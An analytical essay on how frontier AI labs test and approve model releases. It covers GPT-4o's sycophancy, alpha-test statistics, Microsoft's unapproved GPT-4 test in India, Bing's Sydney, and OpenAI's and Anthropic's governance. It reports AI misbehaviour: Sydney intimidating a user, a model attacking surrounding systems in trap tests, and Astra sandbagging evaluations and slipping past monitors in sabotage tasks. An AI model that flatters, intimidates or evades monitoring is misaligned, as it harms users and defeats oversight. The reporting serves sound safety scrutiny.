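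The A/B test also repeated a bias from training. OpenAI had rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up, then counted thumbs-up ratings when deciding whether the model was good. Those ratings could show whether training had made the model more popular, but not whether popularity was the right goal, so a larger A/B test would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision.

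Average ratings also hid the most serious cases. If 999 people enjoy a compliment and one person is encouraged to stop taking medication, the average rating will still be high. Counting return visits doesn't help, because someone becoming dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success at OpenAI.

A better test would give testers a reason to notice the fault. They could describe a plan with an obvious flaw and record whether the model mentions it. They could also state a false belief and see whether the model agrees. Staff who know what a good answer looks like should then grade the model's answers, rather than asking testers how much they enjoyed the conversation.

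### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its post of 2 May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. "In some cases" it would also run an alpha phase, which interested users could join to give OpenAI direct feedback before launch. It would announce even small updates, with their known limitations.

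In July 2025 Georgetown Law concluded that outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had done these things. The company had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and hadn't arranged for anyone independent to check them.

There is some evidence that OpenAI has followed through since then. In August 2025, *Introducing GPT-5* listed less sycophancy among the new model's main improvements. The GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026 has no section on sycophancy, but it reports on a related problem. In long simulated conversations with users who might come to rely on the model emotionally, 98.1% of GPT-5.5's messages complied with OpenAI's policies. In similar conversations about self-harm, the figure was 93.7%, down from 97.7% for GPT-5.4.

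Those results show that OpenAI measures some of the behaviour it missed in 2025, but not that anyone formally approves a model's behaviour before each launch, or what result would lead that person to refuse. OpenAI now has alignment tests that can block a model, as happened with Astra, but a model can respect every restriction on its actions and still flatter its users.

The evidence for the alpha phase is weaker. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT agent upgrades powered by new alpha models* reported that some users briefly saw an "alpha models" section with experimental agents in ChatGPT. The GPT-5.6 preview page, which is addressed to organisations with account representatives, also mentions an earlier alpha. Neither is clearly the programme OpenAI described, in which ordinary users volunteer to report how a model behaves towards them. OpenAI may have run that programme without publicising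 it. It also promised an alpha only "in some cases", so it hasn't clearly broken that promise.

### What 200,000 clean sessions show

If testers complete 200,000 sessions with a new model and report no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. Statisticians therefore calculate how high the rate could be before seeing no failures became very unlikely.

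If sessions are independent and each has the same chance *p* of a serious failure, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/*n* for large *n* (the rule of three). If there are no serious failures in 200,000 sessions, the bound is about 1.5 failures per 100,000 sessions.

At that rate, a billion public sessions would produce 15,000 serious failures. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users in 2025, who would reach a billion sessions in a week if each had two. The real number of failures could be far lower, even zero, but the alpha alone can't rule out 15,000. Lowering the bound to 100 failures in a billion sessions would take 30 million sessions without a serious failure, far more than most alphas could produce.

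The calculation also assumes that testers notice and report every failure. If they report only a fraction of them, the bound rises in proportion.

| Share of serious failures that testers report | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a billion sessions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 in 100,000 | 15,000 |
| Half | 3 in 100,000 | 30,000 |
| One in 10 | 15 in 100,000 | 150,000 |
| One in 100 | 150 in 100,000 | 1.5 million |

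Testers could miss nearly every instance of a fault like sycophancy, in which case an alpha test with no reports of it is almost no evidence that the model doesn't have it. Reading a random sample of logs helps because the developer then doesn't depend entirely on what testers notice.

Assuming that the sessions are independent is also generous. The 200,000 sessions might come from 200 customers, each of whom ran 1,000 very similar ones. If a failure depends entirely on how a customer has set up the model, the developer has made only 200 observations. The bound is then 3/200, so up to 1.5% of customers could have a setup that causes serious failures.

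The sessions also need to resemble public use, which is probably the hardest condition to meet. Business customers writing code won't reveal how the model treats a lonely teenager at night, however many sessions they run. No formula corrects for people who weren't in the test, so the developer has to recruit testers who are more like the public, or use other evidence for the groups it can't include.

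An alpha test with no reports of serious failure is still good evidence against common faults. If a model failed seriously in one of every 1,000 sessions, an alpha test of 200,000 independent sessions would contain about 200 failures. Even if testers reported only one in 10, the developer would expect about 20 reports.

### How much weight early customers deserve

Customers test the model under conditions that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. They connect it to old software, give it vague instructions and leave it running overnight. They also know their own field, so a tax firm may spot a wrong answer that looks fine to the developer's staff.

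Many early-access partners want the launch to go well. A coding company that plans to offer the model on launch day has little to gain from a delay. It may also want to stay on good terms with the developer so that it gets the next model early. Developers also use early testers' praise in their marketing. In the GPT-5 launch post, OpenAI cited early testers who praised the model's sense of spacing and typography.

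For these reasons, a partner's complaint deserves much more weight than its praise. A company that reports a serious problem even though it wants the model released is acting against its own interest. Its praise shows mainly that the model is useful to it.

Secrecy makes partners' evidence hard for outsiders to use. The GPT-5.5 system card mentions nearly 200 partners in the same sentence as OpenAI's safety tests, but it has no section on what the partners reported. Readers can't tell how many sessions the partners ran, how many serious problems they found or whether OpenAI fixed them. A developer could publish this information without naming any customers. Until it does, readers should treat the number of partners as evidence that people found the model useful, not that it was safe.

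### What to check before an alpha starts

Alpha testers are outsiders who can use the model's abilities, so the developer has to test for severe harm before giving them access. By then, the developer should know whether the model has crossed a capability threshold and whether the safeguards on the testers' version can withstand attack. Alpha testing can't establish either well, because honest customers don't try to build weapons, and the developer shouldn't rely on a malicious customer to find a weakness.

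If customers will connect the model to real systems, the developer should also test how it acts on its own before giving them access. A coding agent that sometimes deletes files can do lasting damage in its first hour. The developer should also test beforehand for behaviour that testers might enjoy or fail to notice, such as flattery, false claims about finished work, and encouragement of a user's delusions. It also needs working logs, a person on duty to read urgent reports, and a tested way to cut off access.

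During the alpha, customers can help measure needless refusals, speed, reliability on long tasks and performance in different languages while the developer's staff continue their own tests. Slow expert studies can also continue, but only if they refine a safety assessment that is already good enough to justify access. If the developer needs a study to find out whether the model is dangerous, the alpha should not start until that study is finished.

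It makes sense to start with a handful of customers for a few days, review the results, and then add more. Staff testers should keep using the model throughout. If they think something is wrong but customers' ratings are excellent, the developer should delay the launch until it knows why the two groups disagree.

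## Stopping partner access from getting ahead of the review

A developer achieves little by holding back a model until its review is complete if a partner is already offering it to the public. The risk is greatest with a large partner that has its own licence, access to the weights and products ready to launch. Microsoft had all of these when OpenAI was preparing GPT-4. In 2022, Microsoft tested the model on users in India without approval from the safety board the two companies had set up to review releases. In February 2023, it put an early version into its search engine, Bing, five weeks before OpenAI announced the model.

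### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and licenses its models for Bing, Office, Windows and the cloud service Azure. OpenAI developed its frontier models on Microsoft's computers. Either company could therefore release a new model to the public, and in 2021 they set up the joint Deployment Safety Board to review models before release.

Microsoft (2023) described the board in an update for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably includes a Microsoft product built on it. Staff prepared documents for the board on how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These drew on adversarial tests and, where appropriate, outside evaluators. The review also included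 a search for abilities that nobody had noticed.

Microsoft then ran a separate review, testing the model inside the finished product with filters and other protections in place. This division of work is sensible because a model can behave differently once a company adds its own instructions and tools. But in describing the board, Microsoft doesn't say who sat on it, whether OpenAI's members could block a Microsoft product, or what would happen if one company went ahead without approval.

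### The test in India

On 23 November 2022 a user in India, Deepa Gupta, complained on Microsoft's support forum that its chatbot Sydney had become rude. According to *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023), when Gupta threatened to report the chatbot, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "alone and powerless". Fortune couldn't confirm that the replies were authentic, but they resembled what Bing users saw the following February. Ben Schmidt, an information designer who drew attention to the post in 2023, said Microsoft's support representative had no idea what was going on.

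Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that Sydney was an old codename for a chat feature "based on earlier models", which it had begun testing in India in late 2020. But an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 through Bing in 2022 without clearance from the joint board, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first denied the story, but the company later confirmed it.

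Microsoft's 2023 statement could still be literally true. The company may have started the Sydney tests with older models in 2020 and moved some users to GPT-4 in 2022. The statement would then be accurate about the codename but misleading about which model some Indian users had been talking to. Gupta complained in the same year as the GPT-4 test, but that doesn't establish which model wrote the replies.

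An approved test in India would have given Microsoft evidence from real users months before the main launch, and the board could have asked to see it. Instead, the public bore the risk, and at least one apparent warning ended up on a support forum, where a representative didn't recognise the product.

### What OpenAI's directors knew

OpenAI's board of directors, which was separate from the joint safety board, was responsible for overseeing the company. thezvi's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker's account of how one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about what had happened in India. An employee pulled her aside after a meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach". Sam Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, told the magazine that the matter "was kind of completely ignored".

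Jurors heard related complaints in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. McCauley testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", Piedmont Exedra reported. Helen Toner, another former director, testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, according to the Daily Journal. In a 2024 interview covered by Fortune, she had already accused Altman of withholding information for years.

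Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a later model to skip an internal safety board, Futurism reported. Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one.

These accounts call for caution because McCauley and Toner helped remove Altman in November 2023 and have a reason to defend that decision, and Musk's lawyers were trying to win a case. The claim about GPT-4 Turbo is one side's allegation. The India account has better support, because Hilton had no vote on Altman's removal and Microsoft confirmed that the test took place. It is less clear why Altman didn't mention the test. He may have wanted to avoid questions or regarded it as Microsoft's problem.

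The directors couldn't respond to a breach they hadn't heard about. In 2023 OpenAI published a safety plan that allowed its board to reverse management's decisions, as Tong reported for Reuters. That power depends on someone telling the directors when a partner has gone ahead without approval. A developer could require its head of safety to report any such breach directly to the directors within two days. This would add little work, though it would lead to some awkward conversations with the partner.

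### The launch of Bing's chatbot

Microsoft opened its new Bing chatbot to a limited group of users in early February 2023. Within days, the chatbot told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine and that it loved him. Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March, Microsoft confirmed that Bing had been running an early version of the model for five weeks, according to GeekWire.

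Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about putting the early model into Bing and had specifically mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" answers.

Microsoft says it worked with OpenAI on extensive red teaming of the model, then ran many rounds of attacks on the chatbot itself before the preview. It says other testers used the chatbot as an ordinary person would. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, wrote that the company's researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms together. Semafor reported his statement in a story about early testers who had run into problems with Sydney.

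These accounts are partly compatible, since Microsoft could have done all that testing, heard OpenAI's objection and decided that the remaining problems were tolerable in a preview. But they conflict over whether anyone could have known about the behaviour beforehand. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab", which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's reported warning. Even if no laboratory test could have revealed the behaviour, Gupta had apparently already encountered it in public use about 11 weeks before the launch.

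The fix was also fairly simple. Microsoft said very long chats confused the model, and it capped them within days of the bad publicity. It could have launched with a cap if earlier reports had reached the right people. In Microsoft's defence, it started with a limited preview to find problems before opening Bing more widely, and the best-known failures were disturbing conversations rather than serious physical harm. A partner that released a model with Astra's hacking abilities in the same way might not have days to fix the problem.

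The joint board's role is unclear. Microsoft says the board reviewed GPT-4, but its description gives no date. If the review came before February 2023, the process allowed Bing to launch despite OpenAI's reported concerns. If it came afterwards, Bing's users had the model before the board had finished reviewing it.

### The partnership since then

It is also unclear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. In October 2023, Microsoft wrote about it in the present tense and expected the process to change. For Astra, OpenAI has described decisions by its own staff and leadership.

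OpenAI and Microsoft still launch models close together. *Microsoft tells court Copilot rarely copies books* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 4 September 2026 Microsoft was selling Astra through Foundry, its service for businesses that build with AI models. OpenAI had launched the model a day earlier, so Microsoft had probably prepared beforehand. Anyone reviewing such a launch should ask who at OpenAI could have stopped Microsoft's release, and whether that person's approval was required in writing.

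Partners can also be more cautious than developers. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk’s Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) reports that in August 2025 Microsoft offered Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI, only as a limited preview on Azure because of safety concerns. By then, xAI had already released the model. A partner's second review can keep a model out of the partner's products, but it doesn't stop the developer from selling the model elsewhere.

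### How to spot the problem and what prevention costs

GPT-4's early release involved an unusually close partnership, but access for smaller partners can also get ahead of a review. The table lists four ways this can happen.

| What goes wrong | Sign of it | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A partner releases the model under its own licence | Members of the public are using the model, but the developer has no approval on file for that product | A contractual veto over any outside use, including tests | Slower launches and harder negotiations |
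| Access spreads to contractors | Logins from unfamiliar places, or more use than the approved staff could account for | Named accounts, expiring credentials and logs | Administration, interruptions and less privacy |
| A partner's launch date fixes the developer's | Invitations or advertisements appear before the approval decision | No public dates before approval | Less time for marketing and planning |
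| A partner runs an old checkpoint | The version in the partner's logs differs from the one approved | Access hosted by the developer, which can replace the checkpoint | Partners must retest their products, and an outage affects all of them |

A veto has to cover more than the official launch. Microsoft could have called its work in India a test, and a contract that required approval only for a "commercial release" might have allowed it. A better clause would require written approval before anyone outside the partner's approved staff uses the model, however few they are and whether or not they pay. It should also state that silence doesn't count as approval. In return, the developer could promise an answer within ten working days.

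The developer must also be willing to enforce the clause. That is easy with a small customer but much harder with a company that has invested billions and owns the computers the developer uses. OpenAI could have complained about India, but cutting off Microsoft would have threatened its own funding and research. A developer in that position should agree on the consequences of a breach in advance. For instance, the contract could require the developer to automatically suspend the partner's access to the next unreleased model, while leaving products that customers already use unaffected.

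A veto is easier to enforce if the developer hosts the model for partners, as it usually does for outside evaluators. OpenAI and Microsoft's arrangement made this difficult because Microsoft provided the infrastructure. Only a few Microsoft teams had access to the models' weights and code, according to the Lokmat Times, which carried an agency summary of the Wall Street Journal's report. This limit helps protect against theft, but one team with a working copy can still supply a product used by millions.

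Partners can reasonably object to hosting because their confidential data has to pass through another company's systems, and they may be unable to adapt the model as much as they would like. A compromise is to run the model on the partner's cloud but let the developer control the encryption keys and the shutdown switch. This only works if the partner's administrators can't override those controls, which an independent security firm should check.

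### When access spreads beyond the people approved

The more partners a developer gives access to, the more likely it is that one of them will give someone else access. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner has a 2% chance of doing so during an alpha, independently of the others. With 10 partners, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With 50 partners, it is about 64%. A developer with many partners should therefore plan for a leak even if it trusts each of them.

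Contractors make partner access harder to control, because a partner may see them as part of its team while the developer has never heard of them. The contract should require the partner to name every person with access, including contractors, and forbid shared accounts. Credentials that expire each week would limit how long a forgotten or stolen login remains useful, provided the named person must confirm their identity to renew them. The developer can then check the logs for activity that is unusual for the account's owner. These measures take staff time. An expired login can also interrupt a long overnight test, so developers should warn users before their credentials expire.

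OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4 much less formally. Nathan Labenz, whose video company Waymark was an OpenAI customer, received access by email at 9 p.m. one day in August 2022, he recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* OpenAI later removed him from the testing programme over conversations he had had, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *From Poetry to Programming*.

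Withdrawing access is a quick remedy for a breach of confidence, but it can also remove a tester who is warning about safety problems. Labenz had taken his concerns about GPT-4's safety to a member of OpenAI's board. Contracts should explicitly allow testers to go to the board, and someone outside the early-access team should check any decision to remove a tester who has reported a safety problem.

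Cutting off someone's access also doesn't erase the answers they have saved, and it is useless once the weights have leaked, as Stable Diffusion's did. For a model that could do severe damage, this is a strong argument for not giving early-access partners the weights at all.

### Dates and old checkpoints

Developers can put themselves under pressure by setting a launch date too early, as OpenAI reportedly did with GPT-4o. A partner adds to that pressure if it has booked a conference, bought advertisements or told customers when the model will arrive. The reviewers' decision then affects another company's revenue and reputation, which makes it much harder for them to ask for another week of tests.

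The simplest rule is that nobody announces a launch date until the developer has approved the release. Partners can still prepare privately for a range of dates, as long as they know that approval may not come. The developer could also leave a week between approval and launch, so that partners have time to train support staff and finish their advertising. Every model would then reach customers a week later, which is a real disadvantage in a competitive market but a small one compared with a rushed review.

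Old checkpoints are easier to overlook because the partner's product works and nobody wants to change it, even after the developer has improved the model's safety training. Bing was running what Microsoft called an early version of GPT-4. Some outsiders inferred from Sydney's behaviour that this version had missed much of OpenAI's later safety training, though bad behaviour alone can't establish that.

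An approval should name the exact checkpoint and safeguards it covers, and expire when the developer replaces either. If a partner needs time to retest its product, the developer can keep the old version running for a few approved staff, but shouldn't let the partner offer it to the public.

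## Who inside the company decides that a model is ready

At OpenAI, the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, the chief executive decides together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the company's safety framework. Other safety staff can advise and directors can intervene, but a normal launch doesn't need either group's agreement.

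### OpenAI

OpenAI's staff write up the tests and safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group reads their reports and recommends what to do. An appendix to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the group's powers. The chief executive or a delegate appoints the members and the chair, and can reappoint members when their one-year terms end. The chair makes the group's final decisions when needed.

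Leadership then decides whether to launch and whether to accept the remaining risk. It can reject the group's advice or decide without the group, because the appendix gives the group no power to "filibuster". This rule keeps a divided group from holding up a launch by never reaching a view, but it also lets leadership go ahead before the group has finished its work.

The board of directors can reverse leadership's decision or order a different one. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but the framework doesn't require leaders to tell the committee when they reject the group's advice. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press a year later that it could request delays, but he wouldn't say whether it had ever stopped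 or changed a release.

According to OpenAI's governance framework, the directors of its subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited oversee the risks that EU rules cover. It isn't clear whether they could keep a model out of Europe after OpenAI's leadership had approved it.

Outsiders could follow little of this process for GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026, it also had good evidence that its safeguards had improved. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of the previous generation. OpenAI had built a trap modelled on the Hugging Face break-in to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attempted this in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not attempt it in any.

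OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with the model two days later, reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Monitoring was one of the safeguards for the launch, so somebody had to judge that the model's better behaviour made up for weaker monitoring.

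That may well have been the right judgement. But OpenAI uses "we" throughout both launch posts and never mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so readers can't tell from them what the group advised or whether leadership followed its advice. A sentence or two in each post would settle this.

### Anthropic

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Under this policy, internal experts assess the risks and draft the Risk Report. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders to do the same. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and deployment.

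Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer therefore has more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group. The officer also reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, and so has the job of spotting terms that would let a partner launch early, as Microsoft did in India. But the policy has no rule for resolving disagreements between the officer and the chief executive. The officer is also responsible for interpreting the policy, so the same person may both interpret the rules and judge a release under them.

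Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model, so many releases fall between reports. If a new public model is significantly more capable than any model whose risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, it must publish a separate analysis.

The current policy also narrows the gap that left Claude Mythos Preview out of February's report. Once Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, but there is still no deadline for making that determination. However, a Risk Report must now include any internal model that Anthropic is using for large-scale, fully autonomous research, which leaves less room to argue about whether a model should be included. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August covers a model identified only as "Model 2" and has a section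 on the review before internal deployment.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its mission, normally get the report after the chief executive and the officer have approved it. According to an October 2026 Fortune report on the company's share structure, the trustees elect a majority of the board and are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. Anthropic's seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The Trust could eventually replace directors who kept approving dangerous releases, but probably not in time to stop a launch due the following week.

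The Trust has gained some powers since February. In an April amendment, Anthropic (2026) let it request an outside review of a Risk Report and required the Trust's approval for the reviewers. Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks them to comment within 30 days. Their objections can therefore arrive more than a month after the decision. Anthropic hopes to complete outside reviews before the board sees the report, but it hasn't committed to doing so.

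Anthropic gives its staff more information than most companies do. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and at least one director must receive any such complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

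Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a safety case for a model that has reached a capability threshold, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before external release. The February 2025 version named DeepMind's AGI Safety Council as one example of such a body. This requirement could amount to an internal veto, but to judge that, outsiders would need to know who sits on the council and whether the chief executive can overrule it. It is also unclear whether the safety case for Gemini 2.5 affected the decision to release that model.

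Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, a leadership team can approve a model, ask for more tests or require further safeguards. Under Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, from the same month, executive officers or their delegates decide after staff have made a case that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 gives "risk owners" responsibility for particular dangers but doesn't identify who approves a release.

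| Company | Who writes the case | Who advises | Who decides | Who can overrule or stop it | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff, in Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board, through its own powers and its Safety and Security Committee | Test results and reasons for the release, with redactions |
| Anthropic | Internal experts, in a Risk Report | Other staff and usually some outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Trust must approve reports that lean heavily on competitors' risks | Redacted Risk Reports and system cards |
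| Google DeepMind | Staff, in a safety case | Unclear | A corporate governance body | Unclear | Model cards and some safety reports |
| Meta | Research and product teams | Reviewers from several fields | A leadership team | Unclear | Model cards or safety reports |
| Microsoft | Staff, with a recommendation | The same staff | Executive officers or delegates | Board has general oversight | Summary of abilities, limits and risk level |
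| xAI | Unclear | Risk owners for particular dangers | Unclear | Unclear | Model cards |

All the decision rules in the table except Anthropic's are more than a year old, and some companies may have changed their practice since. OpenAI's rules date from April 2025, but its May 2026 governance framework still refers readers to them.

### How Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back

Anthropic used to present its framework as a limit on itself. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready.

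Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, removed that language and separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose model could replace rare weapons experts make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers couldn't misuse or steal it. That would probably require security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to the most likely routes to such weapons.

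Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, in which developers acting separately get a worse result than they would by acting together. If one careful company paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace of development. The careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models and to influence everybody else.

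The argument depends on whether a pause would remove more risk than it adds by changing what other companies do. Suppose Anthropic's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, and a pause would remove all of that risk. Pausing would be safer if it raised the risk from other companies by 1 point, but more dangerous if it raised that risk by 3. The policy doesn't estimate either the risk from Anthropic's models or the increase in risk from other companies. The increase is especially hard to know, and a company that wants to continue has an obvious reason to believe it is large.

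To guard against fooling itself, Anthropic requires stricter approval when a comparison with competitors' risks plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. Both the board and the Trust must then approve the Risk Report. If the company also judges the industry's overall risk to be high, it must publicly explain how its models and safeguards compare with its rivals', how the comparison affected its decision, and what it did to push for regulation.

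OpenAI's own clause on competitors lets it lower its safeguards after another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without them. OpenAI adopted the clause in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that it split safety experts. OpenAI has to confirm the other developer's release, while Anthropic's argument also covers what competitors would probably do during a pause, which makes Anthropic's version easier to interpret loosely. However, OpenAI requires no special approval from its board.

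In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund give the most careful account of the arguments on both sides. They research AI governance at GovAI, and they came round to the change after a "rather negative" initial reaction. They worry most that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a clear promise to pause would have brought public anger and perhaps new regulation, but a Risk Report disclosing high risk won't cause the same reaction. Other developers may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

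Williams and Freund reply that the old promise was weaker than it looked. A footnote in the policy's second version already let Anthropic relax its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause in any case, and they would rather it explained its reasoning than used the footnote. They also point out that the new policy didn't weaken any safeguard already in place.

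That defence is fair about the future, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for benefiting for more than two years from a commitment that many people believed was firm, while doing little to correct them.

Williams and Freund also report an argument made by Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic. If crossing a threshold forces a company to pause or buy very expensive safeguards, the company has a reason to decide that it hasn't crossed. Events in February give this some support. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 was below its threshold for automating the work of a junior researcher, but acknowledged that it was getting hard to rule out that the model had reached it, and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one. A critic could reasonably say that Anthropic raised the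 threshold just as its models were reaching it.

Since then, Anthropic has been more willing to say that it has crossed a threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company determined that it had met the new threshold, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic based its decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model was still below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

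The filing gives some support to Karnofsky's view, because Anthropic declared the threshold met before it was sure about any one model. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks early, so the new policy may not be the only reason for the declaration. It is also unclear what the declaration requires. The policy makes outside review compulsory when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold. Anthropic could avoid this requirement if it keeps finding that its research programme has crossed the threshold but no current model has, though the Trust could still ask for a review.

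### Who should have the final say

People who want executives to decide point out that executives answer for the result and can act quickly. A chief executive knows what the tests found, what customers need and how a delay would affect others, including security teams that could have used the model to fix flaws. OpenAI disclosed that Astra might be a Critical model within a day of reaching that conclusion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

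Both decisions show that executives can hold back even when it costs money, but both companies were under unusual pressure. OpenAI's models had recently broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's announcement came days after press reports that its staff were afraid of its models. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is probably a better guide to an ordinary launch. Expert testers had doubts about the update, but user ratings were good and OpenAI launched it. Nobody outside the company was monitoring the decision, and the people who wanted the launch also decided how much weight to give the testers' doubts.

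An internal safety body with a veto would have made those doubts harder to set aside. Its members can read the raw results and talk to the testers, and nobody judges their work by how many users a new model attracts. The main objection is that a group that can only block releases may block too many, because it would be blamed for a disaster but get no credit for a useful product. A time limit on its reviews would address delay but not excessive caution.

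OpenAI already uses a narrow veto in the alignment evaluations that Astra had to pass before staff could use it. A test with a fixed pass mark is easier to enforce than a committee's opinion, but it only covers dangers that somebody thought to test for. Committees have a weaker record. In India, Microsoft bypassed the joint Deployment Safety Board, and OpenAI hasn't credited the Safety Advisory Group with stopping any well-known launch, though the group may have changed some launches privately. Its members also depend on leadership for reappointment each year, so a veto alone wouldn't make the group independent. A veto would work better if OpenAI's board appointed the members.

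Directors or trustees are less exposed to the pressure to launch, and they have legal authority over the chief executive. They can also consider whether the company should be taking a risk at all, which is an awkward question for a safety team to put to its own boss. But OpenAI's directors couldn't intervene in a test in India because they hadn't heard about it. A board can also be unable to use its authority against a popular chief executive. OpenAI's directors removed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave.

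That episode was about Altman's honesty in general, not about releasing a particular model. Delaying one launch by a month is a much smaller step than firing the chief executive, and staff would be less likely to revolt over it. Kolter has refused to say whether his committee has ever delayed a launch, so the best available test of board oversight remains secret. OpenAI could publish how many launches the committee delays each year without revealing anything about the models.

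Outside parties have the least to gain from a launch. If one body judged every developer by the same standard, it would also solve the collective action problem, because a company that waited would know that its rivals had to wait too. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. According to its policy, the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all frontier developers and decide which safety arguments are adequate.

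However, outsiders aren't ready to decide whether a model should be released. Apollo Research didn't have enough time to assess Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic over that model came three months after its launch. Researchers also haven't agreed on what evidence would show that a model is safe enough, so an outside body would have to rely on its own judgement, as executives do now. Governments could give such a body legal force, but they would also lack a standard.

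Until there is one, executives should probably keep deciding on releases in ordinary cases but lose the power to override a safety objection alone. If the safety body objects in writing, the launch should wait until a committee of independent directors has heard both sides, perhaps within five working days. The committee could call in an outside evaluator that already has access. This would delay a launch by up to a week, and only when people inside the company disagree. It might have stopped the GPT-4o update if the testers' vague sense that something was off had counted as an objection.

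### Staff dissent in autumn 2026

Several people close to these decisions lost confidence in them during 2026. Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Coxon thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of more than 10% for the risk of extinction within a decade, but considered the risk from current models low.

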